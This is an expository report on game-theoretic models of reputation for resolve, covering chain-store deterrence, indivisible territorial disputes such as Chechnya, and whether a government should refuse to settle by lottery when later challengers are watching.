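# Reputation for resolve as a reason to refuse settlement by lottery

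## The argument against drawing lots when more challengers may follow

A reputation for resolve is others' belief, based on a party's past conduct, that it will fight in similar circumstances. Resolve means willingness to endure the losses of a fight rather than give way. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments fight long wars over territory of little value, and economists used it earlier to explain why an established firm might start a ruinous price war against a small competitor. Two parties who cannot divide what they are disputing could draw lots for it to avoid a fight, but concern for its reputation may give a party that expects more disputes of the same kind a reason to refuse.

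Russia faced such a dispute in the early 1990s, when Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus, demanded independence while other republics inside Russia watched. One of them, Tatarstan, had been pressing for more independence since 1991. *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (Toft 2001) describes how Tatarstan moderated its demands and signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. Chechnya held out, and in December Russia sent in troops. Suppose the Russian government had instead offered to draw lots to decide whether Chechnya would become a state or stay in Russia for good.

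In this dispute Russia is the defender, the party that holds the stake and may face several demands for it or for similar stakes. Chechnya is a challenger, and so is any republic that might make a demand later. A stake is indivisible if sharing it would destroy most of its value to the parties. A lottery settlement is an agreement to let a random draw with fixed odds decide who gets the whole stake. A concession gives a challenger all or part of what it demands; studies of separatism usually call this accommodation.

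### War as a costly gamble

The case for drawing lots comes from the bargaining theory of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that both expect a war to be costly do not settle beforehand and keep what the fighting would destroy. He treated war as a costly lottery. Side A wins the whole disputed prize, worth 1, with probability p, and otherwise side B wins it. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, so war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If both sides value a gamble at its average payoff, both prefer a deal that gives A a share x to war whenever x lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

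In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Now suppose that nobody can split the $100. A coin toss for it is worth $50 to each side, which is $20 more than war because it avoids the cost of fighting. A lottery with uneven odds is also better than war for both sides, as long as each has more than a 30 percent chance of winning.

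### Stakes that nobody can split

Fearon accepted that indivisibility could in principle cause a war between rational governments, but he doubted that it often did. Most disputes have many dimensions, and governments can pay one another, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Even where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties could alternate between them or choose at random. He noted that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

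He also granted that states find such arrangements hard to make. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Doubtless nobody considered having the two candidates alternate as king, which would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. In his view, the obstacle in cases like this is usually domestic politics and has little to do with the nature of the stake.

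*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that an indivisible stake need not lead to war, because the two sides can draw lots for it. Introductory teaching tends to leave this option out. In the lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, for example, war results if the stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. Suppose A would win a war over a territory that only one side can hold with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. War then gives A an expected p(1 − d) of that value and B an expected (1 − p)(1 − d). A draw at the same odds, with no fighting, gives them p and 1 − p, which is more for both as long as d is above zero. The same holds for any mixture of threats, offers and battles, since it ends with each side getting the territory with some probability, and a draw can copy those probabilities without the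 destruction. It holds even for a leader who likes risk and would turn down a fixed share.

For Powell, the difficulty is that the loser may not honour the result. He compares this to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. With Fearon's numbers, a side that has lost the toss gets nothing by keeping its word and an expected $30 by going to war. Drawing lots over Chechnya would have required some way to hold either Moscow or the Chechens to a losing result.

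The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds of winning. Fearon points out that if each is sure of winning, each values the war at $80, and no draw can give both an 80 percent chance. Powell sets this problem aside by assuming that both sides know the true odds.

### The disputes still to come

Even if outside powers could enforce the result and nobody disputed the odds, a government might still refuse to draw lots. The calculation above compares one war with one lottery, but a defender like Russia has other regions to think about.

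A few later challengers are enough to reverse the answer. Agreeing to the toss saves the defender $20. But suppose it also holds several other $100 stakes that nobody has yet demanded, and its agreement leads one more challenger to demand one and get the same toss. The defender then loses $50 on average from a stake it would otherwise have kept. On these figures, it does better to fight the first challenger if doing so prevents more than 0.4 later demands on average, though fighting may not prevent any.

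Walter (2009), in *Reputation and Civil War*, used this reasoning to explain why disputes over self-determination are more likely than other internal disputes to escalate into war and to resist compromise. Governments refuse early challengers, she argues, to discourage others from making more damaging demands later. On her reading, Jakarta fought in East Timor and Aceh to show Indonesia's other minorities that they would suffer heavily for trying to secede, rather than to keep those two territories. This is a strong claim about motive, because a government can want both to keep a province and to deter others, and it would treat that province in much the same way whether it had both motives or only the second.

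The argument comes from the chain-store game in economics, in which a monopolist fights early entrants to its market to keep later ones out. It applies only when observers are unsure what type of defender they are watching. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, distinguish committed defenders, who prefer fighting to conceding even in a single dispute, from uncommitted ones, who would concede if nobody were watching. The defender in the $100 example is committed, because war is worth $30 to it and conceding is worth nothing. If its war cost $60 instead of $20, fighting would be worth minus $10 and it would be uncommitted. It might still fight, so that later challengers think it is committed.

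Walter gives four conditions under which the argument applies, which Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, summarise:

- The disputes repeat, so that a concession to one group raises the possibility of demands from others.
- The issues and the parties are similar enough for a watching group to see the relevance to its own situation.
- Other groups can observe what the government does.
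- Those groups are uncertain about the government. Even after a concession, they cannot be sure whether a resolute government gave in to a strong challenger or a weak-willed one gave in because it did not want to fight.

Similarity is the condition a government can most easily influence. Some of Mikhail Gorbachev's contemporaries thought he could have let the Baltic republics leave the Soviet Union without setting a general precedent. The Soviet Union had annexed them by force after a period of independence, and Toft notes that no other union republic could claim the same. But Gorbachev tried to make republics more similar by raising autonomous republics inside Russia, such as Chechnya and Tatarstan, to the rank of Ukraine and Latvia, which had a constitutional right to secede. He hoped to deter Boris Yeltsin from seeking Russian independence. If he had succeeded in raising their rank, an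 independent Russia might have faced sixteen republics with equal claims to leave.

The timing of the government's offer also matters. Bormann and Savun divide the interaction into seven steps. A challenger makes a demand, the government concedes or refuses, the challenger rebels or does not, and the government again decides whether to concede. Another group that has watched this then makes its own demand, the government responds, and that group rebels or acquiesces. The government could offer a lottery at either of its first two decisions. If it does so straight after the demand, other groups may conclude that asking is enough, but if it does so only after a rebellion, they may conclude that they have to rebel first.

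### The fear of precedent

Governments often treat territory as indivisible, even though land looks easy to divide. Toft argues that a state does this when it believes that letting one ethnic group secede will set a precedent and encourage others to try. The number of groups therefore matters a great deal. Czechoslovakia could split peacefully into Czech and Slovak states because no other potential secessionists remained once the Slovaks had left. Most countries are not in that position, since by her count two-thirds of independent states contain three or more regionally concentrated groups.

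Her account also explains why a government might fight for land that costs more than it yields. She imagines a country with two discontented regions, a poor one that loses the government money and another with oil, gold and defensible mountains. Letting the poor region go would save money but might encourage the rich one to follow, so the government holds on to both.

Toft's own statistical test provides little support for the theory's claim about precedent. She used a dataset of politically active minorities to estimate whether groups rebelled more in states with three or more concentrated groups. The effect was 0.16 on a rebellion scale from 0 to 7, with a standard error of 0.53, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This is partly because 91 percent of the groups in the data lived in such states, which left few others for comparison. She also found somewhat less violence in resource-rich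 regions than in poor ones, and reads this as a sign that governments fight for something other than resources. That may be right, but their motive could be something other than precedent too.

The Russian case is more informative, though it offers evidence both for and against the argument. In Toft's account, Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both Tatarstan and Chechnya, but it fought only over Chechnya, which insisted on full independence. Despite that worry, it negotiated a treaty with Tatarstan, which would settle for autonomy. Toft's later survey, *Self-Determination, Secession, and Civil War* (2012), repeats the claim about precedent and adds that states often look for a solution short of war.

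Similar concerns arise when outsiders propose to divide a country. Fearon, in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, argues that partitions cannot be judged case by case, because their effects reach beyond the country concerned. If major powers support partition once violence passes some level, separatist movements elsewhere have a reason to use violence.

A lottery settlement solves only part of the problem for a government with this fear. The parties can divide the chances of getting a territory that they cannot physically divide, but agreeing to the lottery still sets a precedent. If Moscow had agreed to a lottery over Chechnya and won, the other republics would still have seen that demanding independence could give them a real chance of it, and they could have asked for a lottery too.

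### Whether refusal deters, and whether a draw is a concession

The reputational argument depends on the factual claim that later challengers hold back after watching a government fight, and would have come forward if it had conceded. Governments seem to believe this. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, found them less willing to accommodate a separatist movement where more ethnic groups might follow. But they could be mistaken, and Tingley and Walter describe earlier evidence that such reputations matter as mixed at best.

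Even if refusing to concede deters later challengers, it doesn't follow that refusing a lottery does. A concession is revealing because a committed defender would have fought, but agreeing to a lottery may reveal much less. In the $100 example, the even toss is worth $50 to the defender whether its war would cost $20 or $60. In a single dispute, both types therefore prefer the toss to fighting and to conceding, so an observer who sees the defender accept it learns little about the defender's type. But if observers expect a committed defender to refuse lotteries as a matter of policy, accepting one damages its reputation nearly as much as conceding.

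This change in what later challengers believe about the defender after it agrees to a settlement is the information effect. A lottery also has a payoff effect, a change in how many challengers come forward because a demand is now worth more to them. A region that expects to lose more from war than it gains makes no demands of a government that is certain to fight. If the government would answer a demand with a coin toss, the region has good reason to make a demand, even if its opinion of the government's resolve has not changed.

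## Formal models of fighting one challenger to deter the next

The chain-store game behind Walter's argument dates from 1978, when the German economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns, where 20 local rivals decide one after another whether to open a competing shop. The chain store is the defender, the rivals are the challengers, and each town's market is a stake. When a rival opens a shop, the chain store can fight it with a price war or concede by sharing the market, and all the remaining rivals see which it does. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, works with these payoffs for a single town:

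| Outcome | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Challenger comes forward and defender concedes | 2 | 2 |
| Challenger comes forward and defender fights | 0 | 0 |

Once a challenger has come forward, the defender earns 2 by conceding and 0 by fighting. The defender is therefore not committed to fighting, and in Selten's game every challenger knows this.

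### Why a defender known to be uncommitted never fights

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. In the twentieth town the defender has no later challengers to deter, so it concedes if challenged. The twentieth challenger foresees this and comes forward, since a concession gives it 2 and staying out gives it 1. In the nineteenth town, fighting could benefit the defender only by keeping the twentieth challenger away, but that challenger will come forward whatever happens. The defender therefore concedes there too, and the nineteenth challenger comes forward. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 challengers come forward, and the defender concedes to each and earns 40 in total.

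Selten himself found this result implausible, and economists call it the chain-store paradox. Trockel argues against it with a calculation. Suppose the defender fights the first seven challengers, earning nothing from them, and this keeps the next nine away. The defender has then already earned 45, more than it would get from conceding 20 times.

Even after the defender has fought seven challengers, backward induction still implies that it will concede to the eighth. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attribute this to common knowledge: everyone knows that conceding is the defender's best response, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The eighth challenger did not expect any of the earlier fights, but it has no reason to expect another because it is still certain that conceding is the defender's best response. Groups that might challenge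 a government rarely know its incentives this well.

### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's game and added a small probability that the defender is committed. Milgrom and Roberts, in the same journal issue, introduced the doubt differently. In their model, fighting hurts any defender that weighs its options, but challengers allow a small chance that the defender follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another that it always concedes.

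They suggest several reasons a challenger might have such doubts. The defender could be playing a larger game that the challenger cannot see, or it could have bound itself in advance. It might also be an organisation whose members want different things, so its decisions need not serve any single objective. All of these could apply to a government.

With either kind of doubt, past conduct becomes evidence. Let b be the probability, in the challengers' eyes, that the defender is committed, and let q be the probability that an uncommitted defender would fight the current challenger. A committed defender always fights, so the total chance of a fight is b + q(1 − b). After seeing one, observers who follow Bayes' rule believe that the defender is committed with probability

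b / (b + q(1 − b)).

If b is 10 percent and an uncommitted defender would fight one time in three, a fight raises b to 25 percent. If an uncommitted defender would certainly fight, b stays at 10 percent, because both types would fight. A concession lowers b to zero, since a committed defender never concedes. By Selten's argument, every later challenger then comes forward and gets a concession. If a challenger stays out, b does not change, because the defender has nothing to respond to.

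### How strong the belief has to be

The last challenger gains k from a concession and loses c from a fight, both compared with staying out. An uncommitted defender will concede to it and a committed one will fight. If the challenger assigns probability b to the defender being committed, its expected gain from challenging is (1 − b)k − bc, which is positive only if b is below r = k/(c + k). With Selten's payoffs, k and c are both 1, so r is one half.

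The next-to-last challenger faces a defender that can still gain by deterring the last one. Let v be what the defender gains if a challenger stays out instead of getting a concession, and let x be what the defender loses by fighting instead of conceding. In Selten's game, v is 3 and x is 2. Suppose b is below r, so the last challenger will come forward unless its belief rises.

An uncommitted defender cannot always fight in this position. If it did, a fight would leave the belief at b, the last challenger would come forward anyway, and the defender would have wasted x. It cannot always concede either, because a fight would then prove commitment and keep the last challenger away, and the defender would gain by fighting since v is larger than x. In equilibrium it fights with the probability that makes a fight raise the belief to r, where the last challenger is indifferent between coming forward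 and staying out. After a fight, that challenger stays out with probability x/v, which makes the defender indifferent between fighting and conceding.

Setting b/(b + q(1 − b)) equal to r makes the total chance of a fight b/r. The second-to-last challenger therefore expects (1 − b/r)k − (b/r)c from coming forward, which is positive only if b/r is below r, that is, if b is below r². The same steps add another factor of r for each earlier challenger, so with n challengers left, the next one comes forward only if b is below rⁿ.

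Suppose that k equals c and five challengers are left. The cutoff is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. A first challenger who puts the chance of commitment at 4 percent stays out, because it faces a 64 percent chance of a fight. Of those 64 percentage points, only 4 come from the possibility that the defender is committed, and the other 60 come from the possibility that it is bluffing. Because the first challenger stayed out, the second still puts the chance of commitment at 4 percent. But the cutoff with four challengers left is about 6 percent, so the second challenges.

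The cutoff falls quickly as the number of challengers grows:

| Challengers left | Cutoff if k = c | Cutoff if k = 4c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% |

Kreps and Wilson find this effect remarkably strong. When k equals c, a one-in-a-thousand chance of commitment is enough to deter challengers as long as more than ten remain.

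The last column shows that the reputation a defender needs depends heavily on what challengers have to lose. In the earlier dispute over $100, each side has an even chance of winning a war. If war costs the challenger $75, it gains $100 from a concession and loses $25 on average from a fight, so k is four times c and the defender needs a far better reputation to deter it. If war costs the challenger only $20, as in Fearon's example, it expects to gain $30 by fighting, and no reputation for resolve will deter it.

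### When the fights would happen

Kreps and Wilson trace the play for a prior belief of 10 percent and r equal to one half. In a series of 20 challengers, the first 17 stay out. The eighteenth comes forward because the belief is below the cutoff, which is 12.5 percent with three challengers left. An uncommitted defender fights it with probability one third. If the defender concedes, the last two challengers come forward and also get concessions. If it fights, the belief rises to 25 percent and the nineteenth challenger is indifferent between coming forward and staying out.

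In this version, the defender's reputation deters most challengers without a fight, and the fights that do occur come near the end. This does not fit well with Walter's account, in which governments fight the early challengers. The model produces early fights only if challengers differ from one another or the defender does not know their payoffs.

Milgrom and Roberts let the payoff from staying out vary among challengers, and for some it may be so low that they come forward even when they expect a fight. The possibility that the defender always concedes also gives an early challenger more reason to test it. But a defender that fought every time would not have to fight often. Suppose that every challenger values a fight at zero and staying out at no less than three-quarters of the value of a concession. Then, however long the series, at most 4 challengers would come forward if the initial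 probability that the defender always fights were one in a thousand, at most 9 if it were one in a million, and at most 14 if it were one in a billion.

Since the threat of a price war is enough to deter most entrants, Milgrom and Roberts expect actual price wars of this kind to be rare. They mention early twentieth-century government studies that found established shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants. The same difficulty applies to Walter's reading of Jakarta's motives.

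Kreps and Wilson also consider a defender that does not know whether its challengers would gain by coming forward even if a fight were certain. If the challengers are all alike and each moves only once, the first one nearly always reveals which kind they are, because it stays out if a fight would hurt it. An uncommitted defender fights the first few challengers with substantial probability, because otherwise challengers would come forward even if a fight would hurt them.

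If the defender meets a single challenger repeatedly, the results are the same as for a series of separate challengers, as long as the challenger's payoffs are known. If each side is unsure of the other's payoffs, both have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes a war of attrition. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give way first, with a small chance of giving way itself at each moment.

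Kreps and Wilson solve a continuous-time version in which the two reputations balance when the probability that the challenger is tough equals b raised to the power kx/(cv). With Selten's payoffs the exponent is two thirds, so a defender believed to be committed with probability 10 percent is evenly matched with a challenger believed to be tough with probability 22 percent. Whichever side has the weaker reputation by this measure may give way at the outset. Once the challenger also has a reputation to protect, a small chance that the defender is committed is therefore no longer enough to decide the contest in the defender's favour.

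### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The derivation above assumed that v is larger than x, so deterring one challenger is worth more than the defender loses in one fight. Kreps and Wilson show that early challengers also stay out when v is smaller, if the series is long enough, though play near the end becomes more complicated. The defender's impatience matters more than the size of v. If an uncommitted defender discounts the future so heavily that a permanent end to challenges would not make up for the loss from one fight, it concedes to the first challenger that comes forward.

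A more serious problem is that a single concession destroys the reputation completely. Kreps and Wilson admit that their assumptions favor this result, and remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. The fragility comes from assuming that a committed defender never concedes. If committed governments sometimes gave way, because a challenger was unusually strong or its demand unusually easy to meet, a concession would be weaker evidence and the defender would have less reason to avoid it. The models also give the defender only two replies, which leaves out any settlement in between, such as a lottery.

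The result also depends on how observers interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium with two challengers, r equal to one half and a prior belief of two thirds that the defender is committed. Both types of defender concede to the first challenger, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness and lower its belief that the defender is committed to one quarter. Since neither type fights the first challenger, this odd interpretation is never tested. Kreps and Wilson rule out this equilibrium by requiring that a fight never make the defender look weaker than a concession would, which leaves the equilibrium in the table as essentially the only one. The requirement is reasonable for fights and concessions, but it is an extra assumption about how observers think.

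They suspect that an analyst who chose the initial doubt cleverly enough could get almost any behaviour out of such a model, and they say that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. In the chain-store model, the doubt is that the defender might enjoy fighting. If they had started from the suspicion that the defender might reward polite requests, they would presumably have found defenders building a different reputation.

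The result can hold even when the challengers have no doubt about whether the defender is committed to fighting. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which both challengers know that the defender is uncommitted, but the defender cannot tell whether the second one knows. It would fight the first challenger to deter the second, which might still be unsure. The first challenger realises this and stays out.

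Trockel gets deterrence without even this much doubt by having the defender choose its reply before it learns whether the challenger has come forward. A challenger that expects the defender to fight stays out, so the defender never has to carry out its plan. Trockel argues that the change in timing is harmless because the reply matters only if a challenger appears. But once a challenger had appeared, the defender would still do better to drop the plan, which is the problem Selten started with.

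Selten's induction also requires a last challenger, but a government seldom knows which separatist movement will be its last. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of challengers and a patient enough defender, fighting everyone is an equilibrium even if nobody has any doubts. Conceding to everyone is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns in between, such as conceding to one challenger at regular intervals and fighting the rest. The endless version can therefore explain a reputation for resolve, but it predicts very little. Experiments can test whether people behave as the finite version predicts.

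### When challengers have other sources of news

In the 1982 models, challengers learn about the defender only from what it does. Groups that watch a government can also read its budgets, follow its elections and see leaked memoranda. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds such information to the chain-store game. After each round, everyone sees a noisy signal of the defender's type. Observers update their beliefs first on what the defender did and then on the signal.

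Such news weakens the motive to build a reputation, because it gradually exposes an uncommitted defender whatever that defender does. Full deterrence means that the entry cutoff falls towards zero as the series of challengers grows. Without news, this happens provided that a permanent end to challenges would be worth the cost of a fight, x. Dilmé and Kolb find that with news it happens only if x is at or below a threshold.

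The threshold depends on how long the benefit of one fight lasts. When an uncommitted defender mixes between fighting and conceding, a fight raises the belief to 1/r times the entry cutoff, which is twice the cutoff if k equals c. The news then tends to wear this gain away. For a very patient defender with a low reputation, the threshold approaches

v(E[τ] − 1),

where E[τ] is the average number of rounds before the accumulated news favours the uncommitted type by a factor of at least 1/r. The defender enjoys the rounds before that undisturbed, and they have to be worth at least x. The more sharply the news separates the two types, the sooner this tends to happen. Without news, a patient defender could look forward to an ever larger total from permanent deterrence. With news, one fight buys only a limited number of quiet rounds on average, so beyond some point extra patience does not help.

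In their numerical example, k, c and v are all 1, and a fight lowers the defender's payoff by 5. The signal is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 1 for a committed defender and 0 for an uncommitted one. This is fairly weak evidence, since an observer who started from even odds and guessed the type from a single reading would be right about 63 percent of the time. Even so, their formulas imply that one fight prevents challenges for fewer than five rounds on average, so the defender loses more by fighting than it gains. Full deterrence fails no matter how patient the defender is or how many challengers remain.

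If the prior belief that the defender is committed to fighting is low enough, the first challenger comes forward no matter how long the series is. As the series lengthens, the share of rounds in which an uncommitted defender faces a challenge approaches 100 percent.

But in that example the defender loses five times as much from a fight as it gains from keeping one challenger away. In Selten's game it loses only two thirds as much as it gains, and under Dilmé and Kolb's conditions a patient enough defender would keep full deterrence despite the same signal. Their result therefore matters most for conflicts that do the defender great harm, such as civil wars, and for defenders that outsiders can examine closely, which might include AI agents open to inspection.

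Better information does not always weaken deterrence in their model. Very noisy news can slightly help the defender at some levels of reputation, and a more informative signal can occasionally raise the threshold if the defender is impatient. As the news becomes useless, play approaches the full deterrence result of 1982. As it becomes perfectly revealing, an uncommitted defender ends up in Selten's game, where everyone challenges it. Dilmé and Kolb's results also depend on the series having an end. Without one, full deterrence remains a possible equilibrium whatever the signal, as long as the defender gains more from permanent deterrence than it loses in a fight.

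### Fighting with limited means

In all of these models, a fight lowers the defender's payoff but not its ability to fight the next challenger. Real wars, however, use up soldiers, money and public patience. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) builds models in which fighting draws on limited resources. A defender that fights the first challenger may have too little left to deter the second, and conceding once can preserve the means to deter challengers elsewhere.

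For example, suppose a defender holds two of the $100 stakes and is committed, as before. Everyone knows that it can fight only one war, and both challengers would lose by fighting. If the defender fights the first challenger, it gets $30 on average, but the second challenger can then take the other stake without resistance. If it concedes the first stake, it can still fight for the second, so the second challenger stays out and the defender keeps $100.

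Even a committed defender therefore does better to concede, which is impossible in the chain-store model. A concession no longer shows observers that the defender is uncommitted, because a committed defender short of means would also have conceded. The approach has limits, though, because a defender with three such stakes and the means for one war would concede the first two before it could hold the third, and every challenger would want to be among the first to ask.

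Treisman's example of successful appeasement is imperial Britain, which gave way to the United States on several matters around 1900. It agreed under American pressure to arbitrate the boundary between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in 1901 it accepted that the United States could build and control a Central American canal alone. These concessions freed more of its navy for use against rivals closer to home, above all Germany.

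His contrasting case is Spain under Philip IV (reigned 1621–1665), whose ministers worried constantly about the monarchy's reputation. Spain resumed its war with the Dutch in 1621, fought over the succession to Mantua in Italy, and was at war with France from 1635. The taxes and troops it demanded for these wars helped provoke revolts in Catalonia and Portugal in 1640. Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648 anyway, and it never recovered Portugal.

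These two cases make the mechanism plausible but don't establish how common it is. Britain was conceding to a power it could hardly have beaten in the Americas, so weaker challengers had little reason to expect the same treatment. Spain's refusal to concede was not the only cause of its troubles.

The two approaches make opposite predictions about what follows a costly war. Later challengers should hold back after watching the defender fight if reputation matters more, but should challenge it while it is exhausted if resources matter more. A government could face both effects at once, and the balance would depend on how much of its strength the war had used and how much of that loss the other groups could see.

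## Adding a lottery to the model

In the chain-store models, the defender can only fight or concede. No published model appears to add settlement by lottery while further challengers watch. Miller (1997), in *Using Lotteries to Expand the Range of Litigation Settlements*, argues that many models of litigation imply that the parties should write lotteries into their settlements, but the article concentrates on what the two sides of a lawsuit know about each other. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, model a long line of claimants and a random outcome, but the random outcome replaces war, not the settlement. The five-challenger example below was therefore made up for this report. It adds Powell's costless draw to the chain-store game, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

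### Claimants who can go to court

Lee and Liu's model is still the closest match. A firm faces an endless series of claimants, such as customers who blame its product for an injury. Each claimant names a sum, and if the firm refuses to pay it, a court sets the payment. Only the firm knows whether it is "good" and so tends to pay little in court, or "bad" and so tends to pay a lot. Later claimants see whether the firm settled or went to court, and how much it paid.

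Suppose that a bad firm would pay 70 on average in court and a good firm 30, and that going to court costs the claimant 10. The claimant can ask for 30, which either type will pay. It can also ask for more and end up in court, where it expects 30 from a good firm or 70 from a bad one, minus the 10 in costs. Asking for 30 is better if the claimant is at least 75 percent sure that the firm is good.

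When a firm's reputation is below 75 percent, claimants ask for more than a good firm will pay. In a middle range, both types refuse and go to court, and a bad firm hopes that lucky verdicts will lift its reputation above 75 percent. If its reputation is very poor, a bad firm sometimes pays 60, which reveals its type. The middle range extends lower when the firm is more patient.

Lee and Liu's example is the drug company Merck, which refused to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx. It lost the first case in 2005, with a $253 million verdict, but kept fighting and won most of the others. It then settled 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, far less than experts had predicted.

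A lottery settlement would not help a defender in this way. A verdict is evidence about a firm because a bad firm tends to lose more, but a defender that wins a lottery with fixed odds has only been lucky. Lee and Liu also point out that their firm builds a different reputation from the chain store's. It persuades claimants that they would do badly in court, not that it is willing to fight. Winning a war against separatists may give a government both kinds of reputation, but winning a lottery would give it neither.

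### Five challengers and the payoff effect

Suppose a defender holds five stakes and faces five challengers, each of which wants a different one. Every stake is worth 100 to both sides. A challenger has a 30 percent chance of winning the stake, whether by war or by lottery. War reduces the defender's payoff by 20 and the challenger's by 40. After a challenger comes forward, the defender chooses how to respond.

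| Outcome of one dispute | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger stays out | 100 | 0 |
| War | 50 | −10 |
| Lottery | 70 | 30 |
| Concession | 0 | 100 |

The defender is committed, since it prefers war to conceding. In a single dispute, both sides would still rather draw lots than fight.

If the defender draws lots with all five challengers, it ends up with 350 on average. If it fights the first and this deters the other four, it ends up with 450. The difference comes entirely from the payoff effect. A lottery is worth 30 to each later challenger and a war minus 10, so they challenge if they expect a lottery and stay away if they expect a war.

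The comparison gives a general rule. Let V be the value of a stake, p the challenger's chance of winning it, W the defender's war cost and N the number of challengers. Refusing the first draw costs the defender W. Each later challenger that stays out saves it pV, its average loss in a draw. If refusal deters a share d of the later challengers, and the rest get a lottery, then refusal pays when

d(N − 1)pV > W.

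With five challengers, the condition becomes 120d > 20, so refusal is worthwhile if the chance of deterring each later challenger exceeds one in six. With only two challengers, the chance of deterring the second must exceed two in three, and with 21 challengers, a chance of just over one in thirty is enough. In the earlier dispute over $100, the same rule gives the figure of 0.4 later demands.

This threshold makes refusal look better than it is, because it is based on the defender fighting once and then drawing lots with anyone who still comes forward. After the first such draw, the remaining challengers would expect one too. To keep deterring them, the defender has to fight everyone who appears. It then loses 20 on each of those wars as well, so refusal is worthwhile only if it deters more than half of the later challengers.

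A defender also loses more by bluffing when a lottery is available. If the defender's war cost rises to 80, war is worth minus 10 to it and it is uncommitted. Without a lottery, it loses 10 by fighting instead of conceding and gains 100 for each challenger it deters. With a lottery, it loses 80 by fighting and gains 30 for each challenger it deters. If it had to fight every challenger who appeared, it would need to deter about 91 percent of the later ones to gain from bluffing.

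### Challengers that would fight anyway

If the challengers' war cost is 20 instead of 40, a war is worth 10 to each of them, and all five come forward even if they are certain that the defender will fight. Five wars leave the defender with 250, compared with 350 from five lottery draws. Refusal deters nobody, so d is zero and the condition for refusing can never hold.

The prospect of war deters a challenger only if the challenger's war cost is greater than pV, which is 30 here. The payoff argument against drawing lots therefore depends on the challengers' war costs. If these are low, even a very resolute defender should draw lots.

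A real defender would probably face some challengers with low war costs and some with high war costs. If it is known to refuse lotteries, mostly those with low costs will challenge it, and fighting them does not deter others like them. The wars can still be worthwhile if enough high-cost challengers are watching. Under the stricter rule, at least half of the later challengers would have to be high-cost.

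The example also assumes that a challenger cannot withdraw once it has come forward. In Bormann and Savun's account of separatist disputes, a group whose demand is refused still has to decide whether to rebel. A group that expects rebellion to leave it worse off would back down, and the government would lose nothing by refusing. The government could then refuse every demand and offer a lottery only to groups that took up arms.

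That policy invites imitation. A group with a war cost of 40 could start a rebellion that costs it less than 30, accept a draw worth 30, and come out ahead. The government could wait until the fighting had cost such a group 30. But if both sides' losses build up in proportion to their total war costs, the government would by then have lost 15 of the 20 that a full war would cost it, and the draw would save it only 5.

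### What agreeing to a draw reveals

Once a lottery is available, a reputation for resolve no longer deters challengers. In the last of the five disputes, a draw gives the defender 70 whatever its type. War gives it 50 if it is committed and minus 10 if it is not. Both types would therefore draw lots, so the fifth challenger comes forward whatever it believes about the defender's resolve. Fighting the fourth challenger cannot change this, so the defender draws lots with the fourth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dispute. Selten's paradox returns, now even for a defender that everyone knows to be committed.

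The defender can deter challengers only if they suspect that it would refuse a draw on principle, for example because its constitution forbids giving up territory or because its leaders think it shameful to gamble with a province. Suspecting that it prefers war to conceding is not enough. A moderate suspicion of refusal on principle can be enough. In Kreps and Wilson's formula, a challenger that gains 30 from a draw and loses 10 in a war stays out, with five challengers left, if it puts the chance of such a refusal above about 24 percent. If it could hope for a full concession instead, the figure would be about 62 percent, because it would have more to gain and be harder to deter.

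The information effect depends on which defenders accept lotteries. If committed defenders never do, a single acceptance shows that the defender is uncommitted, and winning the draw does not restore the defender's reputation. Later challengers might then turn down lotteries and hold out for the whole stake. In the worst case, the defender draws lots once, concedes four times, and ends up with 70 instead of 350.

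If committed defenders accept lotteries as readily as uncommitted ones, observers learn nothing from an acceptance, and later challengers can hope for nothing better than the same lottery. In an intermediate case, uncommitted defenders always accept a lottery and committed ones accept half the time. If observers initially put the chance that a defender is committed at 50 percent, one acceptance lowers their estimate to 33 percent.

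Observers' beliefs about lotteries could be self-sustaining. If observers see accepting a draw as a sign of weakness, a committed defender has a reason to refuse, which confirms their belief. A committed defender can accept without losing reputation if observers instead see a draw as a normal way to settle an indivisible dispute. The theory does not predict which belief observers would hold, though experiments on coin flips offer some evidence.

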